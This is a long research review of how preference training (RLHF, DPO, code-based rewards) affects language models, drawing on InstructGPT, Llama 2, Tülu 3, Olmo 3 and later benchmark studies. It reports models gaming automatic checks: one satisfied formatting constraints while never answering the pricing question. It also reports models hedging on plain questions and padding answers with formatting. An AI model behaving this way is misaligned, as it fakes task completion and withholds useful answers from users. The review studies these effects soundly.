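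A side experiment suggests how much the choice of prompts can matter. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of FLAN and T0, two collections of public research datasets rewritten as instructions. Labellers preferred the resulting models to the supervised baseline only 30% and 27% of the time. The baseline, trained on about 13,000 more suitable demonstrations, therefore beat these models by roughly as much as InstructGPT beat the baseline. InstructGPT itself beat the FLAN model 78% of the time and the T0 model 79%. The researchers attribute these results to public datasets favouring tasks that software can grade. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%.

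Suitable demonstrations clearly did a lot, and the preference stage added a substantial further gain whose exact size depends on what one holds fixed.

### Faults and the alignment tax

InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. It accepted false premises, as in the question about eating socks. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was because few training prompts contained them. It also hedged when the answer was plain. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. This was probably because the labellers were told to reward humility about what the model knows. They favoured hedged answers, so the reward model learned to score hedging highly and the policy learned to hedge more.

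Although the model was trained to follow instructions, it got worse at following them as the number of constraints increased, as in a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It also had trouble writing summaries with an exact number of sentences, and often answered in English when the instruction was in another language.

Scores on standard tests fell as well. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", meaning that better behaviour comes with lower ability at some other tasks. They reduced it by also training the model, alongside each PPO update, to predict text from GPT-3's training data. The released results for the largest models, all given few-shot prompts, show both the tax and its reduction.

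| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised only | RLHF without the mix | RLHF with the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning over a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation (accuracy) | 79.1% | 74.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

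F1 and BLEU both measure overlap with a reference answer. Mixing pretraining data into the preference stage made little difference to labellers' preferences, so this remedy for lower benchmark scores seems to have almost no drawback. It recovered less of the lost performance without few-shot prompts. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the supervised model 15.8, and InstructGPT 15.2 even with the pretraining data. Most of that loss was already there after supervised fine-tuning, so the preference stage did not cause all of it.

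The team also tested a stronger KL penalty as an alternative, using the smallest model. Even when they raised the penalty to 100 times its usual value, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply.

### Repeated rounds in Llama 2-Chat

InstructGPT's comparisons came mostly from supervised models, so its reward model was trained on few answers from the policy it was supposed to guide. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a more laborious approach for Llama 2-Chat. Meta collected new comparisons every week, using answers from the latest policy. As the policy improved, Meta retrained its two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and recorded how much better their choice was. Meta used 27,540 demonstrations and more than 1.4 million comparisons to make the models.

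This produced five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to V5. The earlier versions used rejection sampling, in which the policy trained on best-of-n answers as if they were demonstrations. Later training added PPO.

Meta measured progress by each version's win rate against ChatGPT. With Meta's own reward models as judges, Llama 2-Chat passed 50% on both helpfulness and safety after the third version. Llama 2-Chat had been trained to score well on these reward models, which might bias the results in its favour, so the team also used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, as a judge. Llama 2-Chat's advantage was smaller with GPT-4, but the final version's win rate was still above 60%.

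Human raters judged the largest Llama 2-Chat less favorably than GPT-4 did. On about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, with three raters for each, it won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%, which is close to a draw. GPT-4 judged a different set of prompts, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but the difference is a reason for caution about the curve of steady progress, which rests on automatic judges. The human test compared finished models from different companies, so it can't show what any single round of training added. Data, reward models and training method also changed between rounds.

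The third round of training also made the model worse at writing rhyming lines. Meta had trained that version only on samples from the second, and the problem went away once the team brought back the best samples from all earlier versions. After a few turns, the early RLHF models tended to forget instructions such as to answer briefly or to act as a public figure. More comparisons had not been enough to fix this, so Meta built special training conversations around such instructions, after which the model kept to them for more than 20 turns.

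### Who the raters were

OpenAI's main test of InstructGPT used labellers whose feedback had been used to train it. If they shared a preference, such as for a cautious tone or a certain layout, the reward model would have learned it, and the labellers would then have rated the results as better. They followed OpenAI's written instructions and took their questions to its researchers. They were also not a cross-section of users. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

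Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labellers who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the labellers who had. The team also split the training labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the unseen group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they were trained on.

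This result answers the objection that InstructGPT merely learned the preferences of 40 individuals. It doesn't show that labellers and users want the same things, because the new labellers came from the same two vendors, did the same kind of paid work, and, like the first group, hadn't written the prompts. A customer who asks for an advertisement knows the product and the audience, and will notice problems in an attractive draft that a labeller might miss. Agreement among labellers also doesn't show that they notice factual errors.

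Training labellers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, and held-out labellers on 77%. If each labeller independently sides with the majority view 84% of the time, two of them will agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time. A model whose answers the majority favoured on every prompt would then win only 84% of comparisons. Careless disagreement therefore pulls win rates towards 50%, and InstructGPT's real advantage may have been larger than it looks.

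But some disagreement reflects real differences in what people want, and in those cases there is no single correct answer. InstructGPT's data can't separate these differences from noise very well, because only one labeller judged most comparisons, to limit costs. Meta's data gives a hint, because three raters judged each prompt. Their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and was lowest when the two models were about equally good, which are the comparisons that matter most for a ranking.

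### Human evaluation in 2025 and 2026

These results are now of historical interest, since a developer today would learn little from beating a raw base model. Recent human evaluations mostly compare finished assistants, nearly all of which have had some preference training. They are better evidence of which product people like than of how RLHF changed it, but they fix several weaknesses of the early designs.

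On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors write a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models side by side, and vote for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million of these votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that were often compared in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote.

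In 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. Comparisons hold up better over time than absolute judgments. InstructGPT's win rates probably still mean about what they meant in 2022, but its scores out of 7 almost certainly don't, because labellers hadn't seen anything better when they gave them.

In open voting, raters are self-selected, and some may want a particular model to win. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that Chatbot Arena has safeguards such as bot detection and limits on votes per internet address, but warns that telling companies when testing of their model begins, and under what alias, could make manipulation easier. Even without cheating, close rankings can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes, or 3 in every 100,000, can change which models rank highest.

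For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited raters through their employer, Prolific, a company that supplies research participants, rather than relying on visitors. They paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, chosen to cover 22 groups by age, ethnicity and politics. Participants picked their own topic and talked to two anonymous models for at least three turns. Preferences differed most by age. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons over 55. InstructGPT's labellers were mostly young, so their ratings could not have shown a difference like this. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also reports substantial differences between groups of voters on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena.

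After a short chat, participants in the Prolific study declared a tie only 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner, but 65% of the time when judging trust, ethics and safety.

The most demanding design for professional work is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which is built from real tasks in 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compare unlabelled work by models and by an experienced professional, spending over an hour on average on each comparison. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of tasks. Blinding was imperfect because raters can recognise a model by its style, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

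Two experts agreed 71% of the time, almost the same rate as InstructGPT's labellers in 2022. Experts evidently still disagree after an hour's reading, so haste is unlikely to explain all the disagreement in the earlier studies. The experts also wrote down their reasons, which makes this design more informative than a bare vote. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not fully followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors.

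## Training experiments that isolate the preference stage

Labellers preferred InstructGPT to its supervised counterpart 73% of the time, but the two models also differed in their training prompts and amount of training data. A cleaner experiment is to train one model in stages, save a copy after each stage and run the same tests on every copy. The Allen Institute for AI has released such copies, along with the training data, for two model families, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3.

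The preference stage in these models uses DPO instead of RLHF. Language models supplied nearly all the preferences and judged many of the results. The experiments are therefore better evidence about preference training in general than about human feedback.

### Two automatic tests

AlpacaEval 2 replaces the human rater with a language model. The model under test answers 805 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo chooses between each answer and one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote earlier for the same prompt. The score is the tested model's win rate. Because model judges tend to favour long answers, researchers usually report the score with a length correction, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 scores include this correction.

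IFEval uses short programs to check whether answers meet the constraints in its roughly 500 prompts, such as a minimum number of words or exactly three paragraphs. The benchmark has 25 types of constraint, and the usual score is the share of prompts for which the answer meets every constraint in the prompt. A "loose" version also accepts an answer that passes after the program removes an opening line such as "Sure, here it is".

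IFEval tests one checkable part of following instructions, such as whether a response has the requested number of paragraphs, so a nonsensical response can pass. AlpacaEval roughly estimates which answers people would prefer, and an answer that breaks a word limit can still win. Neither benchmark measures how much work is left for the person who has to use the answer.

### Scores after each stage

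Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models on example answers to about 939,000 prompts. For the preference stage, they collected answers from several models, including their own, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate them. The top-rated answer became the preferred one in each pair and a lower-rated answer the rejected one. The last stage used reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checks.

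Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) followed the same three stages in *Olmo 3*, using their own base models. For many of their preference pairs, they simply ranked an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model above one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 after SFT | After DPO | After last stage | IFEval after SFT | After DPO | After last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
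| Tülu 3 8B | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |

The preference stage raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 19 to 28 points in all five models. On IFEval, it added 8.3 points to the smallest Tülu model, but the changes in the other four ranged from a loss of 0.4 to a gain of 2.6. By this measure, most of the models' ability to follow checkable constraints came from supervised fine-tuning, and preference training mainly made their answers more attractive to the AlpacaEval judge.

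The 8B model made the one large IFEval gain because it had the most room to improve and had trained on similar tasks. About a fifth of the prompts that Lambert and colleagues prepared for the preference stage included constraints of the kinds IFEval tests.

Supervised fine-tuning on the right examples can also raise both scores substantially. While choosing data for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned an older model on a basic mixture of 100,000 examples and on versions of that mixture with one type of data added. Adding examples of precise instruction-following raised IFEval from 61.7 to 74.1 and barely changed AlpacaEval, which went from 5.8 to 5.5. Adding conversations between real users and chatbots raised AlpacaEval from 5.8 to 19.2 and slightly lowered IFEval. When a preference stage follows supervised training on poorly chosen data, some of the improvement attributed to it may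 therefore have been achievable with better supervised examples.

The choice of preference data matters just as much. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on one fine-tuned Llama model with five public datasets, keeping the training settings constant. The model started at 72.5 on IFEval. Training on Tülu 3's pairs raised its score to 80.4, while the other four datasets left it between 69.9 and 73.9. A Qwen model improved with all five datasets, by 2 to 10 points. No single number therefore describes how much the preference stage adds to instruction-following. The researchers also scored the pairs with a separate reward model. In four of the five datasets, its scores contradicted the marked preference for 20–30% of pairs.

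### Demonstrations and comparisons from the same answers

Stiennon and colleagues could not tell whether their summarisation model had learned more from comparisons than it would have from better demonstrations. Ettinger and colleagues came closer to an answer by training two copies of a 7B development model, which had already had supervised fine-tuning, on the same preferred answers from their preference dataset. One copy was trained to imitate those answers, and its average over ten tests fell from 70.3 to 64.5. The other was trained with DPO, with each preferred answer paired with a rejected one, and its average rose from 70.3 to 72.9.

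The preferred answers were no longer good enough to be worth imitating, but the model still improved by learning from the contrast with worse answers. Its IFEval score, however, fell from 79.7 to 76.0 with imitation and to 75.2 with DPO.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used contrast this way in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They started with the 8B Tülu 3 model after supervised fine-tuning and kept the Tülu 3 preference prompts, but discarded the answers and GPT-4o's ratings. A small Qwen model with 3 billion parameters generated all the preferred answers, and an even smaller one with 1.5 billion generated all the rejected ones. No human or model compared the answers in any pair, because the researchers assumed that the larger model's answer was better. When they later had GPT-4o compare the answers, its judgments matched that assumption 80.5% of the time.

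| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, writer of the rejected answers | 7.2 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Qwen 3B, writer of the preferred answers | 17.8 | 64.0 | 57.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 12.2 | 71.3 | 57.2 |
| The same model after DPO on the Qwen pairs | 36.1 | 78.6 | 63.4 |
| The same model after DPO on the original pairs | 32.8 | 80.4 | 63.0 |

DPO raised the 8B model's score from 12.2 to 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 71.3 to 78.6 on IFEval. Both final scores are higher than either Qwen model's, even though the Qwen model that wrote the preferred answers had a lower IFEval score than the 8B model had before DPO. Training on the cheap pairs worked about as well on average as training on the original pairs, whose GPT-4o ratings had cost roughly $10,000.

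Geng and colleagues explain this with a proof about a simple classifier. A student that learns from a weak teacher's labels picks up the teacher's mistakes, but if it moves towards one weak teacher and away from a weaker one, it learns the difference between them, which on average points towards the right answer. When the classifier has many dimensions, the remaining errors mostly do not line up with the student's own, so the student can end up better than both teachers. A language model is far more complicated, but the proof at least shows that the effect is not paradoxical.

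Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the gap in quality widened to about half a point on a five-point scale, then levelled off. The 8B model got worse when the preferred answers came from the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, and the rejected answers came from models with 32 or 14 billion. The researchers suspect that DPO was then teaching it to avoid answers better than its own.

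### Reading the two gains

Results from this one model can't establish whether preference training improves appeal more than obedience, because the answer depends on how the gains are measured. After DPO, the model's score rose 23.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.3 on IFEval, a threefold difference, but the two scores started in very different places. The gains are about equal when measured by the reduction in failures. AlpacaEval losses fell from 87.8% to 63.9% of comparisons, a reduction of 27%, and IFEval failures fell from 28.7% to 21.4%, a reduction of 25%. When measured by odds, the gain is again larger on AlpacaEval, where the odds of winning rose by a factor of 4.1, while the odds of passing on IFEval rose by a factor of 1.5.

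The 70B Tülu model is a clearer case because the scale doesn't matter there. Its AlpacaEval losses fell by 32%, but its IFEval failures fell by only 3%. The model improved a lot at something IFEval does not measure.

Some of that is probably real help, such as a fuller explanation or a better guess at what the user wanted. AlpacaEval compares whole answers, and few of its prompts depend on a constraint that code could check. Some of it is probably presentation that appeals to a model judge. The length correction does not adjust for headings, bold type or a confident tone. Someone would have to check the answers for correctness to separate the two explanations.

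### Whether a few good examples are enough

In 2023, two papers argued that most of this training might be unnecessary. *LIMA* described a 65-billion-parameter base model fine-tuned on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training. Human raters found its answers at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of prompts, and at least as good as those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, on 65%. The paper proposed that a model gains almost all its knowledge and ability while learning to predict text, so fine-tuning only has to teach it which style of answer to give.

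*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* went further by not changing the model's parameters at all. Its method, URIAL, puts general instructions and as few as three example answers before the user's question. A GPT-4 judge scored base models with this prompt about as highly as chat versions of the same models, including a Llama 2-Chat model that had been through RLHF.

Much of the view that fine-tuning teaches style fits the theory, in which preference training can make good answers common without adding new ones. Tülu 3's large AlpacaEval gains are also consistent with this view, because AlpacaEval rewards style. But they are evidence against the claim that 1,000 examples are enough to teach style, since preference training still added about 20 points after training on more than 900,000 demonstrations.

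Results in mathematics are harder to explain. Preference training raised the 8B Tülu model's score from 76.2 to 84.3 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 31.5 to 42.0 on the harder MATH test. The model could still just be using existing abilities more reliably. If so, preference training should help little when the model gets many attempts at each problem, because the earlier version would already solve the same problems occasionally. Ettinger and colleagues gave the Olmo 3 reasoning model up to 32 attempts at competition problems, and the version after DPO still solved more of them than the version before. At least for that model, the preference stage did more than pick out answers the model was already giving fairly often, though 32 attempts are too few to rule out answers that the earlier version would have given once in a thousand attempts.

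Labellers still preferred InstructGPT when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. Base models have since become easier to prompt, partly because developers have changed the training data. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in the later part of Olmo 3's base training. A prompt that gets good answers from such a model is drawing on demonstrations from base training rather than from later fine-tuning.

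Whether supervised fine-tuning can match reinforcement learning may also depend on the amount of training data. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B Qwen base model on maths problems with known answers and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on about 15,000 correct solutions, one per problem, matched reinforcement learning on maths but fell behind on the other tasks.

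The researchers suspected that the comparison was unfair because reinforcement learning had trained on eight attempts per problem. When they gave supervised fine-tuning as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had used, about 39,000, it performed nearly as well. When they also included the incorrect attempts, for a total of about 138,000 examples, it performed equally well. They attribute the improvement to rare solution methods, which a small dataset tends to miss.

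Imitation can generalise as well as reinforcement learning, but in this experiment it took 138 times as many examples as LIMA used. The best version of imitation beat reinforcement learning, but 90% of its examples came from the model already trained with reinforcement learning, so that training had to happen first. Hou and colleagues used answers that software could mark right or wrong, so their result applies only loosely to preferences about tone or usefulness, where there may be no correct answer to copy.

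### Human or synthetic preferences

The value of human labels is in question if a rule as crude as "the bigger model is right" can replace a judge. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) gave each source of data the same budget and compared the resulting models.

The researchers trained three base models, Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to answer requests helpfully and to summarise Reddit posts. For the synthetic data, an 8B Tülu model generated both sides of each conversation and two candidate answers. A 32B Qwen model then voted 32 times on which answer was better. A synthetic pair cost about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries. The researchers estimated the cost of a human pair at $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers. For helpfulness, $400 therefore bought 307 human pairs or about 39,000 synthetic ones.

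Every model went through supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers and then DPO on the pairs, so the experiment compares data sources for both stages together. OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-20b judged the answers to 2,048 prompts per task by comparing each with one that people had preferred in an existing dataset. Two of the researchers checked 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with one of them 72% of the time and with the other 76%, while the two researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time.

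Synthetic data came close to its best results with $200 to $400. Spending more helped little or did harm. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79% when the budget rose to $1,000, and more of its answers broke off mid-sentence. Human data for the same money hardly improved on the untrained models. At $13,000, which bought 10,000 pairs, the best human dataset beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. Human data never matched synthetic data on summaries.

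Banerjee and colleagues say that human data requires a budget roughly two orders of magnitude larger for helpfulness, but the budgets they tested are 33 to 65 times apart. They trained no helpfulness models on budgets between $1,000 and $13,000, so the crossing point for Llama and Qwen could be well below $13,000.

Results varied a lot between the human datasets. One dataset inferred preferences from Reddit votes, and training on it made all three models worse. Votes reward jokes and early visibility as well as useful answers. The best human dataset came from annotators who compared assistants' answers under explicit guidelines. Mixing human and synthetic data did not help. With Llama on summaries, every mixture scored between 52% and 56%, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone.

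This is good news for small developers, but it doesn't make human feedback unnecessary. Models both wrote the synthetic labels and scored the results, so any bias they share would favour synthetic data. The one-cent price also excludes the cost of any human feedback used to make the labelling model. The experiment suggests that human judgement is an expensive way to teach a base model the basics of being an assistant, but that it may be worth paying for later, once synthetic data has stopped helping.

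### Longer and more formatted answers

A model trained with DPO can write better answers than those in its training data because DPO pushes it in whatever direction separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones. Style can overshoot the training data in the same way. Geng and colleagues showed this with a 3B Llama model that averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. They then ran DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two. The average rose to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When both answers in each pair had three headings, the average barely changed.

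Real preference data contains many such differences, and length is the most obvious. In a fifth of the pairs judged by a GPT model in Olmo 3's unfiltered data, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. The length gap was similar in pairs where a larger model's answer was automatically preferred to a smaller model's, because larger models write longer answers.

In *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to a textbook on RLHF, Lambert prints the 70B Tülu 3 model's answers, before and after DPO, to the question of what RLHF is. The earlier answer is four plain paragraphs. The later one is nearly twice as long, with five numbered points, a list of applications and a list of challenges, most of them introduced in bold. Lambert judges that the two contain similar information. One example cannot show how typical this change is.

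Lambert sees some value in this, because many people like a longer, better organised answer, and presentation is part of what makes information useful. But Lambert also describes a period in which researchers used preference training to push small models to implausibly high scores on automatic leaderboards, without a matching rise in people's votes on Chatbot Arena. Presentation that wins a quick comparison can also waste time, since an operator who needs two sentences for an email has to cut the headings, lists and closing summary.

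To make DPO less likely to favour long answers, Ettinger and colleagues limited the conversational part of their preference data to pairs whose answers differed by no more than 100 tokens. The trained model's answers became substantially shorter. Its maths scores fell, since working through a problem takes space, but in informal tests the team almost always preferred the shorter answers. After the final reinforcement learning stage, the length-controlled version scored higher than the one without length control. The researchers think this is because a concise model made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed for each answer.

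With this control in place, the 7B Olmo model still gained 21.5 points from a preference stage on AlpacaEval 2, whose score also corrects for length, so length is very unlikely to explain the whole gain. Preference training also doesn't have to make answers longer. In the helpfulness test by Banerjee and colleagues, the untrained models gave rambling answers that averaged 372 tokens, while the models trained on synthetic data averaged 82 tokens and won more often.

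### Less varied answers

A model that used to answer a question in several ways may answer it in only one after preference training. People often blame RLHF for this loss of variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested when the loss begins, using checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B from each training stage.

The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, from maths and code to stories and contested questions. A separate model converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and they measured variety as the average distance between answers to the same prompt. They tested Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, and Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning first. For Think, they compared only the final answers. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

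| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss in both versions. The preference stage caused a substantial further loss in Instruct but very little in Think, where little remained to be lost. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since Think was trained on answers from only two other models and Instruct on answers from a wider range. The 38% figure for Instruct needs some care because it is the net result of a steep fall and a partial recovery. Instruct's supervised stage began from the Think model, which had already been through its own supervised stage.

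After training, the models used a richer vocabulary on many tasks, so they were expressing the same content in new words. By another measure, 16 answers from the base model were equivalent to about 3.4 distinct answers, compared with about 1.8 for the finished models.

Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, because a base model's answers vary partly by being wrong in different ways. On one coding test, less than 10% of the loss remained among correct answers. On IFEval, however, 83% remained, so the models had also narrowed the range of answers that met the constraints. Stories lost 63% of their variety, but a model judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Someone who reads only one story gets a better one, but a teacher who asks for thirty different stories for a class may well notice that they are all rather alike.

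The narrowing also reduces the benefit of sampling a model repeatedly and taking its most common answer. On GSM8K, doing this with 16 samples raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points, but it added only 0.4 points for Think, which was right 93% of the time on the first attempt. On TruthfulQA, it made every model less accurate, because a model's answers tended to agree on the popular falsehood.

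## Automatic checks of whether instructions were followed

People who compare two answers judge each one as a whole, so they can prefer an answer that breaks an explicit constraint. Suppose a user writes, "Explain to a child, in exactly two sentences, why the sky is blue. Don't use the word 'light'." Answer A is: "Sunlight looks white, but it is really all the colours of the rainbow mixed together. When it reaches the air, the blue part bounces around much more than the red part. So blue comes to your eyes from every side of the sky!" Answer B is: "The sky is blue because it is blue. It is very pretty."

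| Requirement | Who or what can check it | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly two sentences | Code | Fails, with three | Passes |
| No use of "light" | Code | Passes, if "sunlight" counts as a different word | Passes |
| Explains why the sky is blue | A reader | Passes | Fails |
| Suits a child | A reader | Passes | Passes |

Most people would prefer A, but a program that checked only the first two rows would score B higher. If labellers pick A, preference training makes the model more likely to give answers like it, including the extra sentence.

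*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a 7B Qwen assistant wrote pairs of answers to real users' prompts. Skywork, a reward model that ranked fourth on a public leaderboard, picked the better answer in each pair. DPO on these pairs raised the assistant's length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 36.2 to 41.5 but lowered its strict IFEval score from 72.5 to 68.0. The loose IFEval score, which ignores opening and closing lines and some font markings, hardly changed (75.0 to 75.8), so many of the new failures probably came from an added introduction, a closing remark or bold type. A judge might not penalize these, but they can break software that expects only the answer.

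### IFBench and unfamiliar constraints

IFEval's 25 types of constraint are public, and developers often generate training data to improve performance on them. By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test whether models could follow constraints they had not been trained on.

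IFBench has 58 new types of constraint. Some came from language model users, who told the researchers what they had tried. The researchers wrote others to cover skills such as counting and copying, and kept only constraints that a short Python program could check. Each of the 300 test prompts adds one or two constraints to a user's prompt held back from a public collection of chats. For example, a response might have to include exactly five numbers, contain two statements for every question, or use only words whose length is a prime number.

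Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. The finished 8B Tülu 3 model scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to the familiar constraints. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because the new constraints are also harder. For example, writing one paragraph in words of prime length is harder than writing three paragraphs.

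Their training experiments are better evidence. Adding more IFEval constraints to a model's training raised its IFEval score but had less effect on IFBench. The researchers also varied the numbers inside the constraints. In one case, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences was tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on a different range consistently did worse than models whose training included the tested range. The models had evidently learned particular constraints, and even particular numbers, as well as any general skill.

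The preference stage also looks less effective on IFBench. In the 8B Tülu model, it cut IFEval failures by 31% but IFBench failures by only 6%, from 79.3% of prompts to 74.5%.

Scores have since risen a lot, but unevenly. In May 2026, Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, published IFBench results from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%, and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%. The leading Claude models scored between 54% and 59%, although Claude Opus 4.7 ranked near the top of the company's general index. Ai2 wrote that IFBench had not saturated, meaning that it could still distinguish between good models. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from the index because of saturation. The spread of scores in May fits Ai2's view better, though newer models may have narrowed it. The company still runs the test, and Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*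 lists Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, ahead of Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, both with 82.9%.

### Rewards from code

A program that grades answers for a test can also grade them during training. Pyatkin and colleagues took ordinary instructions from Tülu 3's supervised data and added up to six constraints to each, avoiding contradictory combinations. The model being trained generated 16 answers to each prompt. A program then checked each answer against its constraints, and the reward was the weighted sum of the constraints met.

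They updated the policy with GRPO, a variant of PPO without a value function. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for all answers to the same prompt. If a prompt has one constraint and 4 of its 16 answers meet it, the average reward is 0.25. Before rescaling, those four answers have an advantage of 0.75 and become more probable, while the other twelve have an advantage of −0.25 and become less probable.

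Unlike learned rewards, rewards computed by code need no labels. A full score means that the answer met every constraint, whereas a reward model's score has no such fixed meaning. A correct program also works as well on strange answers as on ordinary ones, which a reward model does not. But the program checks only what it was written to check, so answer B would get full marks.

Pyatkin and colleagues also used code to build preference pairs for DPO from the same prompts, pairing an answer that met every constraint with one that missed at least one. When training started from the 8B Tülu model after its preference stage, GRPO reached 89.7 on IFEval and DPO reached 79.7. On IFBench the scores were much closer, at 30.6 and 29.3, so most of GRPO's advantage was on familiar kinds of constraint. Suitable pairs were also hard to find, because the five models that supplied the answers met every constraint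 only 6% to 26% of the time.

With more varied constraints, GRPO's gains on IFBench were much larger, but they had a cost, which a third version of the training reduced:

| 8B Tülu 3 model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the preference stage | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Then trained with code rewards | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Then trained with code rewards and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

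Training with rewards from automatic checks undid more than half of the AlpacaEval gain from preference training. In one example, the model had to work out what price would maximise a flower shop's profit, and to answer in at least 972 words with six highlighted sections and certain keywords. The trained model repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold and never mentioned the price.

The version in the last row changed the reward for answers that met at least one constraint, adding 1 if a preference reward model scored the answer highly and subtracting 0.5 otherwise. This recovered most of the AlpacaEval loss but kept only about a quarter of the IFBench gain.

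A model can score very well on an automatic test of instruction-following and still do badly on other benchmarks. After training with code rewards alone, a Qwen base model scored 53.7 on IFBench, higher than GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it won only 1.1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons and solved 15% of the GSM8K problems. Those low scores were to be expected, since nobody had trained it as an assistant.

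### Passing the check without answering

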